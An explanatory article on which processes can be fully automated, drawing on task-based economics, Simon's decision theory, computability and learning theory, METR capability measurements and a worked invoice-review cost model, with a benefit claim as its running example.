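# Which processes can be fully automated, and why some decisions stay with people

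## What it means to automate a process fully

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Examples include the power loom, the automatic telephone switch, the software banks use to approve loans and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that draft reports and write code. People have long disagreed about how far automation can go. Some economists and technologists argue that machines will eventually take over every process they can perform. Others argue that certain decisions stay with people because they depend on unrecorded knowledge, on unsettled value choices, or on someone being answerable for the result and open to challenge. Part of the dispute comes from the word "automation", which people use both for a machine taking over a single piece of work and for a whole operation running without staff.

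### Tasks, processes, jobs and decisions

A task is one unit of work with an output, such as reading a scan or checking an income record. In *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)*, the labour economist David Autor (2026) defines a task in nearly the same way and distinguishes it from a skill, which is a worker's capability at performing tasks. A process is a linked series of tasks that ends in a result. A job is the set of tasks that one worker does. Jobs and processes rarely coincide. A benefits officer may do two tasks in each of several processes, and five people may work on one process. A decision is a choice between courses of action. It may be a single task inside a process, and some processes exist only to produce a decision.

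A claim for disability benefit has all of these in it. Countries handle such claims differently, but a simplified version has seven steps, each of them a task:

1. Receive the form.
2. Check the facts, by comparing the claimant's statements with records of identity, income and treatment.
3. Predict the claimant's capacity for work.
4. Weigh doubtful evidence, such as two medical reports that conflict.
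5. Decide whether to grant the benefit.
6. Give reasons for the decision.
7. Hear an appeal, if the claimant brings one.

A process is fully automated when it runs from input to result without anyone acting on or approving individual cases. In partial automation, machines do some of the tasks and people do or approve the rest. A fully automated benefits process would have no official handling or approving individual claims, but claimants would still fill in the form, officials would write the rules, engineers would maintain the software, and auditors might study error rates across finished claims.

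Common usage is looser than this. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines process automation as assigning to a machine at least one task, or at least one link between two tasks. By that definition, an office that scans its incoming forms has automated its claims process, even if officials do everything else by hand. A count of a company's "automated" processes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

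At the other end of the range, partial automation can come very close to full automation. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, reproduced in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), 453 professionals did writing tasks, some with access to ChatGPT. A third of those with access reported submitting its first output unedited. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting the text in. A person submitted every text, but many had hardly worked on theirs, so human review has to mean more than a person's presence. It requires someone to examine the machine's output and have the power to change it.

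### The economists' task model

Economists who study automation mostly use a task model, which treats production as a range of tasks, each done by people or machines. Autor's simple version orders the tasks from those where machines have the greatest relative advantage to those where people do. Technology sets a cut-off along this line, beyond which only people can do the tasks. Either can do the remaining tasks, so each goes to whichever does it more cheaply. If an official checks an income record for five dollars and a program does it for ten cents, the task goes to the program.

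In this model, automation moves the cut-off between machine tasks and human tasks. A task that only people could do becomes one that machines can do more cheaply. Improving a machine that already does a task doesn't move the cut-off. Robots have welded cars for years, for example, so a better welding robot takes no further task from people. New tasks can also appear at the human end of the line, so the list of tasks left to people can grow as well as shrink.

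Whether a task can be automated depends on what a machine needs to perform it. Conventional software needed explicit rules. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task "routine" if a programmer could write it down as such rules. Much human work could not be written down this way because it draws on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state.

Whether a machine does a task "more cheaply" than a person depends on what else the machine could be doing. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) revived an example from a 1960 paper by Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of AI research. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Simon expected an employer to keep fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are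 faster at both jobs, because an hour of computer time saves more human work in arithmetic than in dictation. This reasoning holds as long as machine time is scarce enough that using it for one task means giving it up for another.

### Why automating most tasks falls short of automating the process

The task model assigns a cost to each task separately. But the tasks in a process depend on one another, and one of the model's basic notions, according to Autor, is that automating some tasks does not make the rest unnecessary.

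Suppose the benefits office automates six of its seven steps and keeps officials only to judge doubtful evidence. It has automated 86 percent of the steps, but every claim with conflicting reports still needs an official, and the office must keep recruiting and training people who can read a medical file. The office could process claims with clean evidence from form to letter without an official and send the rest to staff. Only the first route would then be fully automated, and the useful figure would be the share of claims that take it.

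Errors add a second difficulty. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad step ruins the whole product. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas, gives the everyday examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code partly works. If each of seven steps is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all seven are right only about 70 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is 93 percent. Unlike the shuttle's failure, a mistake in a benefit claim can be corrected on appeal, but only if the claimant appeals.

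In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which changes how much the employer would gain by automating the next. Firms may therefore do best to automate several tasks together or none, even while the machines improve smoothly. On this account, measures that add up each task's exposure to automation will overstate how many workers it displaces.

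The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides production into steps (what other economists call tasks), each done in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person works unaided. In an augmented step, AI produces the output and a person verifies it. In an automated step, the output goes straight to the next AI step without anyone checking it. The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, with the data scientist checking only the report. A single AI step between two human ones needs its own check, so automation in this sense exists only inside a chain. The check costs the same however long the chain is. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because a human step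 in the middle would break the chain and require another check.

To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI can perform with data on which tasks people already use it for and the order in which tasks occur. Steps done by AI cluster together far more than they would by chance. Similar steps are more likely to be done by AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps are too. AI does a smaller share of the work when the steps suited to it are scattered, even if the number of suitable steps is the same. Chaining would explain all of this, but so might a simpler cause, such as some workflows having all their material in digital form. In the model, even a chain that covers every step ends with a person verifying the last output, so the process as a whole is still only partly automated.

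When the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches, it also needed new handsets, new telephone numbers and new directories, according to a 2024 study by Feigenbaum and Gross that Autor reproduces. Callers were used to giving the operator an exchange name, which a numeric dial could not transmit, so the company mapped letters to the digits. Callers now did part of the operator's work, so AT&T had to teach them to dial, using newspaper and radio announcements and film previews.

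### Simon's programmed and non-programmed decisions

Simon's 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision* drew the classic distinction between programmed and non-programmed decisions. Gorry and Morton's *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971) quotes his definitions: a decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and "a definite procedure has been worked out" for it, and non-programmed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured and consequential". Simon placed most decisions on a continuum between the two. He and Allen Newell had already separated well-structured from ill-structured problems in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints one of their examples, in which an executive drafts a sick-leave policy and the things that matter may be words rather than numbers.

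A clerk who follows a rulebook makes "programmed" decisions, even without a computer. Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured" because "programmed" can suggest that a computer is involved. They applied these words to Simon's three phases of a decision, which are noticing that a choice is needed, working out the possible actions, and choosing one. Their example of a fully structured decision is reordering stock when demand, delivery times and costs are all well known. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity and the order follows automatically. If one or two phases lack such a procedure, the decision is semi-structured, and a computer can help a manager with part of it. According to *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019), this work is the source of the present distinction between decision automation, where software makes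 the choice, and decision support, where it informs a person who does.

Simon gave three reasons why a decision might lack a ready procedure: the problem may never have come up before, its nature may be elusive or complex, or it may be so important that it deserves its own treatment. The first two concern what people know how to do, but the third would apply even if a good procedure existed. This third reason is the earliest sign in this literature that difficulty may not be the only reason a decision stays with people.

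The continuum also doesn't provide a permanent list of human work. Simon wrote in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that whether a problem is well structured depends on both the problem and the power of whatever is trying to solve it. A decision that was non-programmed for the computers of 1960 may therefore be programmed for those of 2026.

### Four questions inside one

In a 1960 paper, Simon expected that within much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically capable of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations". He added that he was not predicting how people would use them, though the two points are often conflated. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, similarly argues in its summary that as the technical problems were solved, the choice between person and computer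 would depend less on feasibility and more on "the economic and other consequences". That phrase is broad, so it is easier to divide it into four questions.

Whether a machine can do a task is a question of capability alone. The answer is yes if some machine, given the right inputs, produces an output as good as a competent person's.

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person it would replace. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of computer vision, found that machines could take on two tasks that together fill about 13 percent of zoologists' time. For both tasks, partial automation was the most that made economic sense, because the models cost too much to develop and people still had to interpret the results.

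The time and effort a person needs to check whether a machine's output is right vary a great deal between tasks. An official can compare a claimant's stated wages with a tax record in a minute, but may have to wait a year to confirm a forecast of the same claimant's capacity for work next year.

Full automation also depends on whether the law and the public accept it. A legislature may reserve a decision for an official, or citizens may reject a machine's ruling however accurate it is. One recurring concern is accountability, which means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for a decision and can face sanctions for it. Another is contestability, which means that the person affected can learn the grounds for the decision, challenge it and have it changed.

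A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A program might predict people's capacity for work better than any official, and at little cost, but leave the office unable to tell whether the prediction in a given case was sound. A legislature might also permit full automation of a step that no machine can yet perform.

### The seven steps at first sight

Receiving the form seems to be the easiest step in the benefit claim, since a web page can do it. Checking the facts seems easy when they are in a database, such as a date of birth or last year's wages, and harder when they are in a handwritten letter from a former employer. Both steps are near the programmed end of Simon's continuum. A machine might predict capacity for work well, since the task resembles other forecasting from past cases, but the claimant's illness may be rare, and there may be no record of how the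 good days differ from the bad ones.

Weighing doubtful evidence looks hard to automate. A family doctor may write that the claimant cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, while a specialist who saw the claimant once reports no limitation. An experienced official may have a strong sense of which report to trust but be unable to explain why. The decision itself could look easy or hard to automate, depending on the case. When there is a points score and a legal threshold, it only requires comparing two numbers. But if the claimant is right at the threshold, someone has to decide how bad it is to refuse a person who qualifies, compared with paying one who does not.

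Giving reasons would have looked hard to automate ten years ago. It now looks easy because a language model can write a clear, courteous letter in seconds, but that letter may not state why the claim actually failed. The appeal looks hardest to automate because it can bring new evidence and reopen every earlier step. The claimant may also want another person to listen, for reasons that have little to do with the ruling's accuracy.

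## The argument that a machine can in principle do any task

Weighing conflicting medical reports and hearing an appeal looked like the hardest steps of the benefit claim to automate. According to a well-known argument from logic and physics, a machine could in principle do both as well as an official, however hard that is in practice. Much of the case for full automation starts from this conclusion. For example, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds an economic model on the assumption that enough compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems) can replicate all human work.

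### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer can carry out any definite procedure, given enough time and memory.
2. The brain is a physical system, and a computer can simulate its behaviour as closely as any task requires.
3. Performing a task means producing the right output from the input.
4. Therefore some machine can perform any task that a person performs.

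The claim about definite procedures is called the Church–Turing thesis. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church and the British mathematician Alan Turing separately defined what it means to calculate by following rules. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, with a finite table of rules that fixes each move. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Church's definition used a notation for functions, but it covers exactly the same calculations. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if it has the other's table, which is why one laptop can run any program. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea, but in ninety years nobody has found a procedure that a person can follow and a Turing machine cannot.

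The Church–Turing thesis applies only to procedures that someone could write down. A clerk who adds up a points score follows such a procedure, but an official who senses that a medical report is unreliable may not. The premise about the brain covers such cases, because neurons produce the official's judgment and obey physical laws whose consequences a computer can work out step by step. This premise is a claim about nature, so it could be false in a way that the thesis could not. It would be false if the brain relied on a physical process that no computer can approximate.

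Two features of the brain seem to threaten this argument. First, tiny differences in a brain's state may grow into large differences in behaviour, so a simulation would soon diverge from the person it copied. This would matter for predicting what a particular official will say, but it matters much less for automation, which needs a competent ruling and not the identical one. Second, neurons behave partly at random, but a simulation can include random numbers.

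The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and that a simulated brain might understand nothing. This makes no practical difference for many tasks, because a simulated calculation gives the same sum as a real one, and a simulated assessment of an income record gives the same finding. Physical tasks need more than a simulation, since someone has to connect the computer to a machine that can lift, cut or drive.

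The argument concludes only that a suitable machine is possible, and it includes no method for building one. Current AI systems don't simulate brains, and developers may find much more efficient ways than simulation to get the same outputs.

### Problems that no procedure can solve

Turing's 1936 paper also shows that there are well-defined problems for which no machine can solve every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is to work out, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

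To see why no program can do this, suppose someone has written one, called Predictor, that is always right. A programmer could then use it to build a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Predictor's answer is "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary receives its own text, Predictor has to predict what Contrary will do with that same input, and Contrary then does the opposite. Predictor is wrong whichever answer it gives, so no such program can exist.

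People, like machines, have no general method for telling whether a program will halt. For example, a program could try one set of whole numbers after another, looking for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and stop if it found one. Anyone with a general method would have known at once that this program never halts, but mathematicians took about 350 years to prove it.

A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it, but many of its cases can still be easy. For example, no program can check, for every possible program, whether it meets its specification, yet engineers and software test and verify particular programs every day. The limit applies to any method meant to work in all cases, whether a person or a machine carries it out.

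### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A more ambitious objection is that people can do something no machine can. It starts from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any formal system F strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and so G is true.

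In 1961 J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, used this result to argue against the idea that minds are machines. A machine that does mathematics by fixed rules corresponds to some system F. The machine cannot prove F's own G, but a mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can match the mathematician. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum effects inside neurons. If Penrose is right, the premise about simulating the brain is false.

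The most damaging reply came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had answered a similar argument in 1960. The mathematician has proved only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. This may be easy to establish for a textbook system, but nobody knows how to do it for a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a human mathematician can do.

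People are also not obviously consistent. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms that seemed evident to him, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and Turing pointed out in 1947 that it sets no limit on the intelligence of a machine that may make mistakes. In 1962 another philosopher, C. H. Whiteley, applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true and say so without contradiction, but nobody would conclude from this that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

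Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems no person could ever solve, though the theorem doesn't show which.

Most logicians who have examined the Lucas–Penrose argument reject it, largely for the reasons Putnam gave. Even if the argument were sound, it would exclude very little work from automation. Deciding a benefit claim, for example, doesn't require an official to recognise the truth of a Gödel sentence, and even in mathematics, AI systems now write proofs that other programs check line by line.

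### Computable, learnable and affordable

So the objections from logic do not refute the conclusion, but it is a weak one. There are about a million billion ways to fill in a benefit form with 50 yes-or-no boxes. That number is finite, so a table could in theory list the right ruling for each completed form. The task is therefore computable, even though nobody knows the right ruling for most rows. "In principle" can mean that a correct program exists, that someone could find it from the data available, or that someone could afford to run it. People often switch between these meanings when they make claims about what machines can do.

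Learning theory, a branch of computer science, deals with finding a program from data. In its simplest model, which grew out of work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984, a learner starts with a list of candidate rules and a set of past cases with known answers. It throws out every rule that gets any case wrong and keeps one of the survivors. The survivor is likely to work well on new cases if

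m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where

- m is the number of past cases;
- H is the list of candidate rules, and |H| is how many there are;
- ε (epsilon) is the highest error rate on new cases that the user will accept;
- δ (delta) is the risk the user will accept of ending up with a rule worse than that, because the past cases happened to be unrepresentative;
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The derivation of the formula starts with bad rules, meaning those that are wrong in more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random case right with a probability below 1 − ε, and m cases in a row with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m cases right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

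Suppose the right rule is one of 2^100 candidates, the number that 100 yes-or-no choices can specify, and the office will accept a 5 percent error rate (ε = 0.05) and a 5 percent risk of doing worse (δ = 0.05). Then ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, and dividing their sum by ε gives about 1,450. The same calculation for other lists gives the following numbers.

| Candidate rules | Past cases that are enough |
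|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 199 |
| 2^100 | 1,447 |
| 2^1000 | 13,923 |

Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 14 to the number of cases needed. A benefits office with tens of thousands of finished claims could therefore learn quite a complicated rule, if its past rulings were right.

The formula guarantees much less for decisions that arise only a few times in a generation. A government deciding whether to abandon its currency may find ten useful precedents. With ten cases and only eight candidate rules, the formula can guarantee only that the error rate will be at most 51 percent, which is about as good as tossing a coin. The formula also assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same population. Currency crises don't meet this assumption, because each one leads governments to change the banks and treaties that shape the next.

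A machine could still learn the right rule from fewer cases than the formula gives, because that number is sufficient but may not be necessary. The shortage of cases gives people no advantage, since no finance minister has lived through 1,450 currency crises either. Neither the minister nor the machine has a track record long enough to show that their judgement is reliable.

Pretraining weakens the worry. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text before adapting it to a particular task. This makes some rules far more plausible than others, which is much like shortening the list of candidate rules. If it cuts the list from 2^100 to 2^10, the number of cases needed falls from about 1,450 to about 200. Actual models often need fewer cases than the formula suggests. A network with a billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings,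 for which the formula gives more than 200 billion cases. Developers routinely adapt networks of that size with a few thousand.

Pretraining helps more when the rare decision closely resembles common ones. A currency crisis resembles bank failures and debt defaults, and the historical record contains many of both. A decision about a technology with no precedent resembles fewer past decisions. The shorter list of candidate rules must also still contain the right one, and a handful of cases can't confirm that it does. Pretraining can supply a better candidate, but confirming even a single candidate at the 5 percent level still takes 60 cases, as the table shows.

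A known, correct program can also take far too long to run. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a computer could in theory find perfect play by working through every line. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games. Restrepo cites a peak capacity of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers combined. Even if they could examine one game per operation, they would need 10^99 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Chess programs can still beat every human player because they only have to play better than their opponent.

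Simulating a brain takes far less compute than solving chess, but still a great deal. Restrepo also cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. If a simulation needed no more than that, all the world's computers could run between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, fewer than the number of people who work in a large city's hospitals and schools. A simulation that included the chemistry of each neuron would need much more compute. In Restrepo's model, work counts as replicable if it requires a finite amount of compute, however large, so machines could be able to do all work and still be far too expensive to use for some of it.

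### How far machines have come

Finding out which tasks existing machines can do requires measurement. The most widely cited figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 percent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing.

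METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. An AI agent, meaning a model with software tools that let it act, then makes six attempts at each task. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In symbols, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

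p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the machine works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A series of a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

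Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. By the spring of 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the strongest models, and METR warned that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added harder tasks. Using them, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the exponential growth had continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

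The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5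 hours.

METR's choice of tasks limits what anyone can infer about other work. Its main tasks are mostly software problems that come with complete instructions and can be scored by a program. The people it times are new to each task, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a new contractor and may take an experienced member of staff much less. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing results that no program can score. It found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

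The November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes.

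Evidence from ordinary workplaces also points to the limits of current AI models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Those projections were converted from scores on a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, and the conversion may account for some of the gap.

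A benefits office could find some encouragement in the trend, but little in the current level. Its easier steps, such as comparing a stated wage with a tax record, resemble METR's tasks because a program can check the answer. Weighing two doctors' reports is closer to the judgement tasks. The office would also need a success rate far above 50 percent. METR does not publish a horizon for 99 percent success, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks.

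Some acts count only when a person performs them, and longer horizons would not change that. In the general argument, performing a task means producing the right output, which is true of checking an income record. But a program does not apologise by writing a flawless apology for a minister, or vote by marking a ballot paper.

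## The argument that competition will automate whatever can be automated

Even if a machine can do a task, somebody has to decide to use it. A benefits office that wanted to run without officials would have to buy the software, move or dismiss its staff, and accept the results. People who expect full automation usually say competition will lead organizations to make that choice. They argue that anyone who keeps paying people for work that machines do better will lose out to someone who doesn't.

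The popular version of this argument is the maxim "everything that can be automated will be automated". Many writers credit it to Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and emerita professor at Harvard Business School, but usually without citing a page or speech, and the attribution remains unconfirmed. The maxim also fits poorly with her published work. Her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* contrasted automating work with "informating" it, which means using the same technology to give people new information about what they do. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) wrote that the trade in data about people's behaviour "is not inevitable", and accused Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, of conflating "commercial imperatives and technological necessity".

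### From "can" to "will"

The maxim gives no reasons. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, supply some. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy, and it ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs there. They start from the conclusion that a machine can in principle do any task, and their reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

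1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in a largely fixed order, soon after each becomes possible.
2. Nobody can suppress a technology for long if it quickly gives its users a large advantage and has no good substitute.
3. AI that replaces workers is such a technology. Its output can grow without more people, while the output of AI that assists workers cannot.
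4. Nations and companies that refuse it fall behind those that adopt it.
5. Machines will therefore take over almost all human jobs in the end.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the third step with cleaning rooms. A better vacuum cleaner helps a cleaner, but every room still needs a person in it. If a robot can do the whole job, a manufacturer can build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that AI tools versus AI replacements is a false choice, because somebody will build the replacements whatever anyone else does. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where a barrier can slow the water but not keep it from reaching the valley floor. They separately claim that full automation would be good, largely because they expect it to bring medical cures and abundance.

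The cleaning example makes the third step look stronger than it is in other kinds of work. One person can clean only one room at a time, but one official might supervise software that decides ten thousand claims a year. Removing that official would save very little per claim. An employer's gain from full automation depends on how many people the partly automated process still needs.

### What the history supports

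Most of the essay's evidence concerns invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the 1930s. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who called such multiple discoveries "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one". As a recent example, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

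The argument's other evidence is that separate civilisations came to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes.

This is good evidence that many inventions don't depend on a particular inventor, but weaker evidence that people will use an invention once they know about it. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico knew about the wheel and made small wheeled figures, but nobody there used carts, probably because there were no horses or oxen to pull them. The convergence also had large gaps. The Aztecs had no iron weapons or ocean-going ships, and their empire fell within two years, though smallpox and Cortés's local allies were major causes. The conquest supports the claim that societies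 without a technology can lose to those that have it, but it counts against the claim that every society develops the same technology independently.

Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that people restrained, nuclear power and human cloning. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but it could burn coal and gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test because these have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. They also mention Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. Human cloning is harder for them to explain, since no country has developed it. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that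 only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

The nuclear case shows that somebody will build a powerful weapon, but not that everybody will. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many others that could build them have chosen not to. The conclusion about automation needs the stronger claim, because it covers almost every job in every country.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a technology is easy to restrain when people have a substitute that works about as well and costs little more. Experienced officials may be such a substitute for software that hears benefits appeals, and a country that keeps them does not give its rivals a quick and overwhelming advantage. By the essay's own test, then, automated appeals look more like nuclear power than like nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues could reply that industry will develop the software anyway, so the benefits office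 could get it for almost nothing. That would make automated appeals tempting, but a government could still decline them without falling far behind.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published three weeks after the essay, Drago rejects complete determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies come first. The historical record can't easily settle the dispute, because each side can choose examples that support it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) see the leading debates about AI's future as mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and only secondarily about material facts.

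### Two firms and a reviewer

The claim about competition doesn't depend on history, and an invented example shows when it holds. Two firms process invoices for other companies. Both use the same AI system, which costs $1 per invoice and gets 3 percent of invoices wrong. Each error costs the client $300. One firm also has people check every invoice, which adds $4 per invoice and catches two thirds of the errors. Competition has pushed prices down to costs, so the firm without reviewers charges $1 per invoice and the firm with them charges $5.

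A client who considers errors will add the expected loss from them to the price. Without review, the total is $1 plus 3 percent of $300, or $10. With review, it is $5 plus 1 percent of $300, or $8, so the reviewing firm costs less overall and keeps its customers.

Suppose, though, that clients notice only half of what errors cost them. The two services then seem to cost $5.50 and $6.50, and clients leave the reviewing firm even though it would save them money. They also leave if the machine improves enough. At an error rate of 1 percent, the true totals are $4 without review and $6 with it, so review is no longer worth its price. In general, the reviewing firm loses its customers when

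r > s × k × e × L

where

- r is the cost of reviewing one invoice;
- s is the share of their losses that clients take into account;
- k is the share of errors that reviewers catch;
- e is the machine's error rate;
- L is the loss from one error.

Three further conditions must hold. Clients must be able to switch firms easily. Both firms must be free to stop reviewing, because if the law required review, both would charge $5 and neither would gain. And the reviewing firm must have no other income to cover the difference.

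A third firm could spend less by reviewing only the most doubtful invoices. Suppose the AI system can pick out the most doubtful tenth, and these contain half of the errors. Reviewing them costs 40 cents per invoice, averaged over all invoices, and catches a third of all errors.

| Cost to the client per invoice | No review | Review of all | Review of doubtful tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% errors, clients count every loss | $10.00 | $8.00 | $7.40 |
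| 3% errors, clients count half their losses | $5.50 | $6.50 | $4.40 |
| 1% errors, clients count every loss | $4.00 | $6.00 | $3.40 |

The third firm, which automates only part of its process, has the lowest costs in every row. Competition has cut the human work by nine tenths without removing it. Full automation becomes the cheapest option only when the error rate falls below 0.4 percent, or below 0.004 percent if each error costs $30,000. These results depend on how well the machine identifies doubtful invoices. If it assigns the same confidence to its mistakes as to its correct results, reviewing a tenth of the invoices would catch few errors and the third firm would lose its advantage.

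Competition pushes firms to drop human work that costs more than clients think it is worth. It can remove useful checks when clients can't see the losses, and it can preserve a small amount of human work for a long time when the remaining errors are expensive. Neither result matches the maxim. Restrepo's model also contradicts it, because it includes work that is never worth automating even though machines could do it.

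### Competition between states and institutions

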